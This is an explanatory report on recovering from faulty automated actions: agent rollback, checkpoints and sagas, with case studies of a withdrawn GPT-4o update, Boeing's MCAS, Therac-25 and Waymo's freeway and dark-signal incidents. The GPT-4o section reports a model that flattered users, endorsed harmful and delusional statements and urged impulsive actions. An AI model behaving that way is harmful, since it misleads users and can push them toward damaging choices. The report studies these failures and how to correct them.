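- *Task reversal* undoes the completed steps of an unfinished task.
- *Compensation* takes a new action to offset an effect that has already left the company's systems.

| Operation | File | Database | Payment |
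|---|---|---|---|
| Version rollback | Stays wrong | Stays wrong | Stays sent |
| State restoration | Returns to the old text, if it was in the saved folder | Stays wrong, if it runs on another server | Stays sent, and the agent may forget it |
| Task reversal | Returns to the old text | Returns to the old number | Doesn't go out, if the agent hadn't sent it yet |
| Compensation | Not needed | Not needed | Stays sent, but the company may get a refund |

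Version rollback repairs none of the damage from this invoice, but it may prevent the same mistake on the next one. The other three operations can repair damage but leave the faulty version in service, so a company may need several of the four after one bad update.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions or other state between tasks. Only 27 offered any rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. The survey describes its counts as estimates rather than a census, but it searched specifically for work on rollback, so the shortage is probably real. The 27 also include a mix of state restoration, task reversal and compensation for outside effects, with compensation the rarest.

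### How a checkpoint works

State restoration relies on *checkpoints*, saved copies of chosen state to which a system can return. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a checkpoint system for agents that work on files:

1. Before each call to the language model, the system saves the conversation so far and a snapshot of the working folder.
2. As the agent works, the system logs every model response and every tool result.
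3. An agent that is stuck asks for a list of earlier checkpoints, chooses one and writes a note about what went wrong.
4. The system deletes files created since that checkpoint, brings back deleted ones and reverts changed ones.
5. The agent resumes with the old conversation plus its note. The system reads the earlier steps from the log and doesn't repeat them, so an email sent before the checkpoint doesn't go out twice.

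Even within the folder, the system doesn't restore empty directories or most file permissions. Outside the folder it restores nothing.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 other systems, which save different things. LangGraph saves messages and progress through a workflow but not the files. Cline, a coding agent, saves project files and links each snapshot to a point in the task history. E2B saves an entire virtual machine, including its memory and running programs. None of these could reverse the invoice agent's payment or restore a database on another company's server.

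### How compensation works

Task reversal and compensation often use a *saga*, an idea from database engineering that, according to Ding and colleagues, researchers have adapted for groups of language-model agents. A saga divides a long task into steps and pairs each step with an action that offsets it. For the invoice, the pairs would be:

1. Edit the file; to offset this, put back the old text.
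2. Change the account number; to offset this, write back the old number.
3. Send the payment; to offset this, request a refund.

If a step fails, the program runs the offsetting actions for the completed steps in reverse order. If the bank rejects the payment, for example, the program writes back the old account number and then the old text.

The order of the steps affects how likely the company is to need a refund. Suppose each step fails 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the payment comes first, there is a 0.95 × (1 − 0.95²), or 9.3 percent, chance that it succeeds and at least one of the two later steps fails. Putting the payment last removes this risk, but the company may still discover afterwards that it paid the wrong account.

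A refund doesn't fully undo a payment, because the recipient or the bank has to cooperate and the company is without the money in the meantime. Some effects, such as someone having read a confidential document, can't be offset at all. An offsetting action can also fail, so the program must be able to repeat it without, say, claiming the same refund twice.

### What to record before acting

Some ordinary operations destroy the information needed to reverse them. In one test task in the AgentRewind study, an agent must remove leaked passwords from a software project's history and recover work that colleagues lost. The lost work survives only in old records that no current branch uses. Removing the passwords involves deleting such records, so an agent that does this first destroys the lost work permanently.

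The invoice agent would need to save at least the following before it acts:

- the old file text and account number, in a place the agent's own actions can't overwrite
- a unique identifier for the payment
- the invoice, the approval and the stored information that led to the payment
- the offsetting action, who can carry it out and by when

It should also record the database entry's version just after changing the entry, so that a later rollback can check whether anyone else has changed it since.

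Ding and colleagues argue that every action should carry a link to the records that justified it. If the company later learns that a stored account number was false, it can follow those links to every payment that relied on it. Without the links, somebody has to search through all the payments.

The identifier must exist before the agent sends the payment, because the agent can crash before it records the result. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that requests a new access credential from a cloud service. The service creates it, but the agent fails before recording it. After a restore, the agent requests and receives a second credential, while the first stays active and untracked.

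If the agent had logged an identifier for the request outside the checkpoint, it could check with the service whether the earlier request went through. Some services also recognise a repeated identifier and return the first result without acting again. The agent has to reuse the logged identifier, because a language model may word its second request slightly differently, and the service would then treat it as new.

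### Experiments with agents that go back

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checked in a fixed order. After each submission, the agent learned only which requirement it had failed first. A run ended in failure when the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

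| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with a monitor that can block each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Return to a chosen checkpoint, with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Returning to a checkpoint did best with both models, although with GPT-5.4 mini its lead over restarting could be due to chance. Unlike restarting, it keeps the good work done before the error. In one task, the agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue a set of images, including six deliberately damaged files that it had to leave unchanged. A wrong setting in the cataloguing program overwrote the six files. The agent that continued without going back made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. The agent that restarted got the originals back but lost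 its repairs each time, and never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. The agent that returned to a checkpoint just before the cataloguing kept its repairs and finished the task.

In another test, the researchers took 50 failed runs and continued two identical copies of each, only one of which could roll back. Rolling back rescued 30 percent of the runs and continuing without rollback rescued 8 percent, so most still failed either way.

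Partial rollback could be worse than none. GPT-5.4 completed 43.9 percent of tasks when the system restored its conversation but not its files, compared with 62.2 percent when it continued without rollback. The restored conversation no longer matched the contents of the folder. When the system restored both but discarded the notes, the agent completed 51.2 percent. A likely reason is that the researchers had set the model to always choose its most probable output, so an agent that returned to the same conversation and files without a note would tend to repeat its mistake.

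*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives more of the decision to a separate reviewer. The agent can request a rollback, but another call to the same language model decides whether to grant it, and also checks the agent's progress at intervals. If the reviewer decides to roll back, further calls look for the latest checkpoint that avoids the cause of the failure. The system then keeps the lessons of the failed attempt and drops claims about the current state that the rollback has made false. Each lesson has to include the conditions under which something failed, because recording only "X does not work" could stop the agent from ever trying X again.

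They compared this method with five others on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments, and questions that require web searches and file handling. The others were a plain agent without recovery, two methods that add written feedback, a search through alternative paths, and an earlier rollback method called GA-Rollback. The table gives the average success rate over the three sets of tasks.

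| Model | No recovery | GA-Rollback | Best of the five other methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 41.0% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 47.7% | 62.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 70.0% | 73.5% | 76.5% |

With DeepSeek-V3, all four existing recovery methods did worse than no recovery. GA-Rollback did worst, at 15 points below no recovery. On the science tasks, GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task, and the new method about once. When and where an agent rolls back therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is able to roll back.

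The new method needed a moderate number of extra model calls. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, it used about ten per task and raised the success rate from 67.9 to 76.8 percent. Rollback without the retained lessons used about twelve and reached only 69.4 percent, while lessons without rollback used eight and reached 70.5 percent. Zhuang and colleagues did not report how many tokens AgentRewind used or how much money it cost, and they set no limit on either, so their larger gains may have been expensive.

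Both studies used environments that could be restored, and in the AgentRewind tests the agent learned from a reliable checker when its work was wrong. The invoice agent has neither advantage when it pays the wrong account. Yu and colleagues note that restoring a checkpoint can't retract an email.

### Five mismatches after a restore

A system can restore a checkpoint perfectly and still leave the agent inconsistent with its surroundings. Wu and colleagues identify five ways this happens:

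- **Missing state.** An agent checks a deployment file and records that it passed. After a crash the record returns, but the file comes back from an old template, so the agent may deploy a file that nobody has checked.
- **Parts from different moments.** The conversation shows that a corrected program passed its tests, but the restored files date from before the correction. Cline lets users restore files and task history separately, so a user can create this mismatch without meaning to.
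- **A changed outside world.** The agent restores a list of people who may receive confidential documents. One of them has since left the company.
- **A different result the second time.** A test that checks a random selection of cases finds a defect, but the agent crashes before saving the result. After the restore, the test selects other cases and the program passes.
- **A forgotten effect.** The agent returns to a point before it paid an invoice, finds no record of the payment and pays again.

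A wider checkpoint that saves everything at the same moment can prevent a restore from losing state or mixing parts saved at different moments. The outside world can still change, so the agent has to check important facts again after a restore. Saving test results as soon as they arrive, and payment identifiers before payments go out, reduces the problems caused by repeated random steps and by outside effects that aren't tied to a checkpoint. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism for handling these two problems or rechecking outside facts in the systems they reviewed.

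### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It even endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

The company's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timing:

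- **Thursday 24 April:** The release began. It was complete on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring usage and user feedback, OpenAI concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

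Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday (The Decoder, 2025). Noticing the problem took longer than reversing it. The patch to the instructions helped users sooner than the rollback did.

Restoring the old model could not undo past conversations or what users had done because of them. OpenAI said the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100,000 of them acted on bad advice, that would be 5,000 people.

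The rollback also left the cause in place. The update had been trained with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Training the next model the same way could bring the problem back, so the company said it would change how it used feedback and add sycophancy tests to its release process. Experts told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before this update, so the restored version was probably somewhat sycophantic too.

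A limited trial can reduce how much there is to undo. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes running one before an agent's changes to itself become permanent. The proposal has not been tested on a real agent. Such a trial could fail as OpenAI's did, by measuring whether users like the model, because people often like being flattered.

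### When everything else has moved on

OpenAI could return to the old GPT-4o because the old model still worked with the rest of ChatGPT. But an update can change a system so that the old version no longer works with it. Suppose a new version of the invoice software merges two database columns into one and deletes the originals. The old version can no longer read the database, and restoring a backup from before the change would lose every invoice entered since. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the old columns and having the new version write data in both formats until they are sure they won't need to roll back. This takes extra storage and work, and it has to be in place before the release.

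Restoring a saved value can also erase changes that other people made after the agent's mistake. Say an agent wrongly raises a customer's credit from $100 to $150, and the customer then spends $30, leaving $120. Restoring the saved $100 would erase the purchase, while subtracting the mistaken $50 leaves the correct balance of $70. A wrong account number can't be fixed by subtraction, so if somebody has changed it since the agent did, a person may have to work out which number is right.

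Copies of bad data are even harder to find. Ding and colleagues point out that correcting a stored fact rarely leads a system to recheck the summaries and plans derived from it. If another agent has copied a wrong account number into next month's payment schedule, restoring the database does not correct the schedule. Users also adapt to the new version, for instance by rewriting their procedures around a feature that the old version lacks.

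### Waiting for approval

A rollback can discard good work along with bad, so companies may want a person to approve it first, but waiting for approval delays the rollback. Suppose the invoice agent starts sending 20 wrong payments an hour. A monitor detects the problem after 30 minutes, and the rollback takes another six minutes. If no approval is needed, the agent sends 12 wrong payments before the rollback finishes. If the approver takes two hours to respond, it sends 52.

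The delay can also make the payments harder to reverse. If the bank cancels payments only within an hour of sending, each payment has a recoverability horizon of one hour. Without the delay, the company could still cancel all 12 payments when the rollback finished. After the delay, it would have sent 52, and 32 of those would already be too old to cancel.

Pausing the agent is a separate decision from rolling it back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists pausing, escalating to a person and rollback as separate interventions. If the monitor could pause the agent immediately and needed approval only to reverse its work, wrong payments would fall to ten. If the approver took two hours, all ten would still be too old to cancel, and legitimate suppliers would also be waiting for their money.

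## Fixes that give the automatic system more authority

If waiting for a person causes harm, an obvious fix is to let the system act on its own. The invoice agent could reverse its own work without approval, and a robotaxi could cross a dark intersection without asking. Both fixes *widen authority*, which means they solve a problem by letting a machine act more strongly, in more situations or with fewer confirmations.

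A company can give a machine more authority by changing one number in its software, but that doesn't make the machine more capable or more reliable. Capability is what a machine can do when everything goes well, and reliability is how often it does the right thing in the conditions it actually meets.

Wide authority is sometimes justified. Auto GCAS can take control of an F-16 from its pilot, but its designers restricted it to one well-tested manoeuvre, used only when a crash is moments away. By contrast, Boeing gave an automatic function on its 737 MAX airliner more authority without strengthening the safeguards around it.

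### What MCAS did

Two 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS was conventional software with no learned component, and it ran as programmed both times.

According to a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), Boeing added MCAS to the MAX because the pilot's control column felt lighter than regulations allow when the aircraft was close to a stall, where the wings lose lift. The engines caused this because they were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted higher and further forward. MCAS monitored the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle passed a threshold in manual flight with the flaps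 up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The column then felt heavier as the pilot pulled back.

Airliners seldom fly at such angles, so MCAS should hardly ever have acted on a passenger flight.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

MCAS began with much less authority than it had in the crashes, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. At first, it could act only at high speed and move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near stalls at lower speeds. Boeing then let MCAS act at those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had a sound engineering reason for the increase, because a stabiliser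 has less effect in slower air and has to move further to do the same job.

The change made the pilot's reaction time much more important. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it takes about two seconds to reach the old limit of 0.6 degrees and about nine to reach the new limit of 2.5 degrees. Under the old limit, a single false activation would have ended before most pilots could respond, so the stabiliser would have moved the full 0.6 degrees however quickly they reacted. Under the new limit, it would move 1.1 degrees if the pilot responded after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten.

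The limit also applied to each activation, not to the total. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with electric switches on the control wheel, but MCAS reset whenever they released the switches. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, starting from the stabiliser's current position. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot moved it back only 1.5, it would be five degrees out of place after five rounds. A sensor stuck at a high reading would keep triggering MCAS however far the nose dropped.

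MCAS activated more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight, and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two activations without correction, the control column became too heavy to move.

### One sensor and a four-second pilot

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. These sensors are exposed and fairly easy to damage. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or having to be repaired, replaced or adjusted.

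Boeing allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor because its hazard assessment didn't rate a false activation as dangerous enough to require a second. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that Boeing rated the failure "major" partly because it expected pilots to react within four seconds. Certain failures that take pilots at least ten seconds to counter are rated "catastrophic", and an aircraft must have specific safeguards against them.

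Boeing had evidence that its four-second assumption might be too optimistic. In 2012 simulator sessions, one test pilot, helped by good teamwork, dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. Two pilots are too few to estimate how often airline crews would be slow, but the slower pilot's result was reason enough to test more. Boeing repeated that result six times in internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. The four-second assumption followed accepted FAA guidance, but a panel of international aviation authorities later found no studies that supported that guidance.

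The assumption also treated a false activation as an ordinary runaway stabiliser, an emergency that pilots train for. But the same faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and produced false speed and altitude readings. This was a common-cause failure, because one part both started the dive and distracted the pilots who were supposed to stop it. Most of them had also never heard of MCAS. On the morning Boeing's managers approved wider authority for MCAS, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave the system out of the flight manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee couldn't establish whether he knew about the change.

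The pilots could still succeed as a fallback. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same kind of fault, but its crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised version of that procedure while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also switched the motor off, but air pressure on the stabiliser made the manual wheel hard to turn. They switched the motor back on to try to raise the nose, and MCAS pushed it down again.

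### The analysis nobody repeated

Boeing engineers noticed both flaws before the aircraft entered service. In December 2015 one of them asked whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his corrections. At a meeting that month, engineers decided to raise the angle at which MCAS activated, a change described in the minutes as an "easy fix". They also discussed a falsely high sensor reading and concluded that there was "no need to redesign", because other systems would react to the failure and the effect of MCAS was small in comparison.

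That view might have been reasonable for the original MCAS, which had a limit of 0.6 degrees, but it was much harder to defend after the limit rose to 2.5 degrees. Aviation Week reports that Boeing never reran its safety assessments for the expanded version. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the design, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he hadn't known at the time that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

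Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. This is compatible with a government inspector general's report, described by AIN (2020), which found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers said they didn't. But telling a regulator that a function has changed doesn't show what happens when it goes wrong.

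Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for its KC-46 military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could deactivate it just by pulling back on the stick.

### What the redesign changed

According to the FAA, Boeing first focused after the crashes on when MCAS activates and resets. Further testing led the FAA to examine the whole system that moves the stabiliser, and it eventually listed seven safety issues. The table shows the four main changes to the flight software and the problems each would have left if Boeing had made it alone.

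| Change | Flaw it removed | What could still happen with this change alone |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | One wrong sensor could activate MCAS | Two sensors with similar errors could activate it again and again |
| MCAS acts only once each time the angle becomes high | MCAS started again after each correction by the pilot | One wrong sensor could still cause a full activation |
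| MCAS stops at a fixed limit, measured from the stabiliser's position when it first acted | Repeated commands could overpower the control column | MCAS could still fight the pilot up to that limit |
| Each flight computer checks the other's stabiliser commands | A faulty computer could move the stabiliser by itself | Both computers could agree on a command based on the same wrong sensor |

The other three issues concerned the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Boeing revised its emergency procedures and pilot training. The warning that the two sensors disagree now works on every MAX, not just those whose airline chose an optional display. The sensor's manufacturer also added an independent calibration check, because a repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's sensor without noticing.

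Patching only the reset rule would have stopped the repeated activations, but one bad sensor could still have pushed the nose down by up to 2.5 degrees. Adding the sensor comparison would probably have prevented both crashes, but pilots would still have had to react in time if the computer fault occurred. The FAA's wider review found this fault, which it considered extremely unlikely, and required that safety after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. That requirement removed the four-second assumption from the design.

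Boeing kept the 2.5-degree maximum and the wider speed range because the aircraft still needed them to meet the handling rules. The redesign left most of the added authority in place and introduced the protection that should have come with it. MCAS is now slightly less available because a disagreement between the sensors disables it for the rest of the flight.

The evidence on pilots is in some doubt because the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilot reaction times during recertification. The charge is serious, but it would be more worrying if the new design still relied on quick reactions.

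In general, an automatic system that gains authority needs a new hazard analysis, and protection that can cope with the worst thing the system may now do. For MCAS, Boeing would have had to work out what a false reading could do at low speed with a 2.5-degree limit, how many times it could happen, and what else the pilots would be seeing and hearing. Existing rules didn't require Boeing to do this analysis. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It recommended updating the rule for modified aircraft to cover new technology in old models, and it still lists that recommendation as open.

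### Fewer confirmations for Waymo's cars

Waymo decided to tell its cars about power cuts, so that they cross dark signals the same way as before but need a person's agreement less often. This is a harder case because the requests for agreement had themselves caused trouble in San Francisco.

The case for the change is good. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars, and its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. The software also settles most requests before an agent replies, so many of the answers make no difference. The cars also have a good general record. Safe Home Alabama (2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that people would typically report to the police.

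Neither number is good evidence about the crossings that the change affects. Dark signals make up a tiny part of all driving, so cars could handle them badly without much effect on the overall crash rate. Most of the 7,000 crossings were made by cars whose software was confident enough to go without requesting help, but the change applies to cars that would have requested it. If 500 of the crossings had involved a request, the other 6,500 would show how the software performs in the easier cases, and the 500 how it performs with a person's help.

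Even if all 7,000 were relevant and none had gone wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,900, by the method used earlier for the pedestrian monitor's false alarms. At that rate, a blackout of the same size could produce three or four errors.

The main argument against the change is that it removes a separate check when conditions are abnormal. The check isn't fully independent, because the agent sees through the car's own cameras, but a person may understand a scene that the software has trouble interpreting, such as a police officer waving traffic through. Officers had to direct traffic at some of San Francisco's intersections during the power cut, so a car that crosses dark signals more freely will encounter officers more often.

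In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars after some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The recall shows that the software could get this kind of intersection wrong, but not that fewer confirmations caused any of the failures. A car that misread an officer's signal with high confidence wouldn't have requested confirmation under the old rule either.

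An earthquake can put out traffic lights, as a substation fire can, but it may also leave rubble in the road. A car that detects only the power outage might cross intersections too readily. Philip Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

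### Evidence that would settle it

Waymo's records of past requests are the most useful evidence. For each request at a dark signal, engineers could work out what the car would have done without an answer and compare that with the agent's answer and with what turned out to be safe.

Suppose they examined 10,000 requests and found 40 in which the car alone would have crossed dangerously. If agents stopped 30 of those crossings but caused five other dangerous ones, the check prevented a net 25. Waymo could weigh that number against the long stops the same requests caused. If agents had prevented five and caused five, the check would have added delay without reducing the number of dangerous crossings.

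The balance also depends on how busy the agents are. On an ordinary day a confirmation takes seconds, so even a check that rarely catches an error may be worth having. In a blackout the queue makes each confirmation take far longer, but the crossings are probably more dangerous too. A yearly average would hide both effects.

Waymo could collect more evidence without adding risk by having the software record its own decision while the car still waits for the agent. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 of these decisions is dangerous, Waymo would need about 37,000 requests with no dangerous decisions. Those requests would have to include crossings at night, in heavy traffic and with officers present, because a large sample from quiet intersections wouldn't answer the objection. Once the new rule is in use, Waymo could check whether it has helped by tracking near misses and long stops per 1,000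 dark signals.

If the results favoured fewer confirmations, Waymo would still need to match the car's added authority with added protection, under the rule from the MAX. For example, a car could still request confirmation whenever it detects an officer or an emergency vehicle, and cross more slowly when it hasn't requested confirmation. The power-cut notice could expire unless Waymo renews it, so that an old notice doesn't keep the looser rule in force. None of these safeguards would help if the software failed to detect an officer, so Waymo would need to test for that failure separately.

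San Francisco has instead reduced robotaxis' authority in some situations where they have caused trouble. The city now uses virtual boundaries to keep them away from large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation. This only works for events known about in advance.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. This order makes sense for most office work, where an unfinished task usually wastes a little of someone's time. It is harder to apply to a car in an intersection, where leaving the task unfinished means blocking other people.

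In the San Francisco power cut, those people included firefighters and an ambulance crew. GSMinfo reports that six Waymo cars blocked one intersection that day, and cites Missy Cummings's estimate that the average robotaxi delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve. At that rate, moving the roughly 60 cars that had to be moved by hand would have taken about 20 hours of people's time.

Putting human control first also requires people who can exercise it. MAX pilots could always switch off the stabiliser motor, but most didn't know about the function they might have to stop. Waymo's agents understood the cars' requests but couldn't answer them fast enough. When a long wait is likely, a car could turn off the road before the intersection and park if there is room. This would keep the human check without blocking the road.

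## Telling a fault that can be patched from a design that must change

Boeing changed the structure of MCAS only after two crashes, although its engineers had noticed the flaws years earlier and decided against a redesign. Such decisions are hard to get right in advance because patches are cheap and most of them work. The argument for a redesign has four premises:

1. Failures recur after a fix.
2. The failures share a cause.
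3. The cause lies in the structure: which parts exist, what each may do, and what each depends on.
4. Changing the structure costs less than the harm that would otherwise continue.

If all four premises are true, another patch is a poor response. The first isn't always needed, because engineers can sometimes find a structural flaw before anything fails, as Boeing's engineers did. But most companies consider a redesign only after a fix has failed.

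### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose software had no learned component. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed its history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) and counted six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some fatal.

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it raised the current of its electron beam about a hundredfold and fired the beam at a metal target. A filter behind the target absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in its path, the patient received an enormous dose. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of them out of the Therac-25 and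 relied on software instead.

AECL then corrected one suspected cause after another:

- After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL couldn't reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, changed how the machine read the switches, and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.
- Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in March and April 1986. If an operator corrected the treatment type within about eight seconds, the software could miss part of the correction and fire the strong beam with the turntable set for electrons. AECL told hospitals to take the cap off the key used for such corrections and tape its contacts open.
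- A patient in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose in January 1987 because of a different bug. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and the software treated zero as meaning that it didn't need to check the turntable.

The last two bugs had little in common as code, but both could injure patients because the program that set up the beam was also the main protection against setting it up wrongly. The Therac-20's software contained the Tyler bug too, but when the bug occurred at the University of Chicago, it blew fuses and harmed nobody because the hardware blocked the beam.

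AECL's final plan in 1987 corrected the known bugs and added independent hardware, including a circuit that shuts the beam off after a single bad pulse. Engineers could have seen that this hardware was missing after the accidents in Tyler, before the one in Yakima. Even without knowing about the counter, they could have asked what would stop the beam if the program was wrong again.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

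Waymo's freeway closures are a harder case, because the company knows much more about the failures than outsiders do. It began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The dates below, up to June, come from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the later filing, 26E086, and Rivers gives the date of the last three incursions.

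- **11 and 19 April 2026:** Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.
- **18 May:** Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
- **8 June:** Waymo decided to recall the software on 3,871 vehicles.
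- **16 to 29 June:** It installed an update. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.
- **1 October to 6 November:** Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times.
- **6 November:** Waymo changed the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.
- **9 November:** Three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.
- **11 November:** California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.
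- **19 November:** Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for police hand signals.

Two of the dates are uncertain. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to freeways to 29 July, starting in Phoenix, but that may be when passengers could use them again. The DMV's order cites three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) dates this to 5 November, so either these were different cars from the three on 9 November or one of the dates is wrong. They are evidence against the 6 November change only if they entered the closure on 9 November.

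The incursions frightened some of the people involved. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a passenger in one of the May incidents said his car sped through a construction zone with police chasing it. The DMV also cited a car on Interstate 280 that tried to pass highway patrol cars while they were holding back traffic. Several officers had to block it with their cars.

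Waymo replied that the Route 101 incursions caused no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, it described the November recalls as "standard steps" in its approach to safety. Waymo also points to its own crash figures, reported by Potter, of 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. An independent analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

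As with dark signals, a good overall record shows little about closed lanes, because they make up a small part of the cars' driving. None of the 11 autumn incursions ended in a collision, but 11 is too few to show that entering a closed lane is fairly safe. Even if each incursion had a 24 percent chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 11.

### How long a fix has to hold

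Recurrence alone doesn't show that a fix failed, so the sequence supports the first premise less clearly than it seems to. If a fix cuts the failure rate per mile by 90% and the fleet then triples its mileage, a company that had 20 failures before the fix should still expect six in the next period of the same length. Mileage can grow quickly. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened a school-bus investigation in October 2025, and they now drive more than four million.

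Even so, fleet growth probably can't explain the autumn incursions. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 13 times in the roughly six months between the start of freeway service and 18 May, about twice a month, and 11 times in the four and a half months between 25 June and 9 November, or 2.4 times a month. If the June update had cut the risk at each closure tenfold, the cars would have needed to meet about 11 times as many closures per month to produce that rate. Fleet growth alone can't account for that. There may also have been more roadworks in autumn, but the update probably cut the risk by much less than a factor of ten.

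Learning this from a period without failures takes a long time. The method used earlier for the pedestrian monitor gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* independent exposures without a failure. (The earlier interval was two-sided, so it used 3.7 instead of 3.) Similarly, *t* months without a failure give an upper bound of 3/*t* failures per month.

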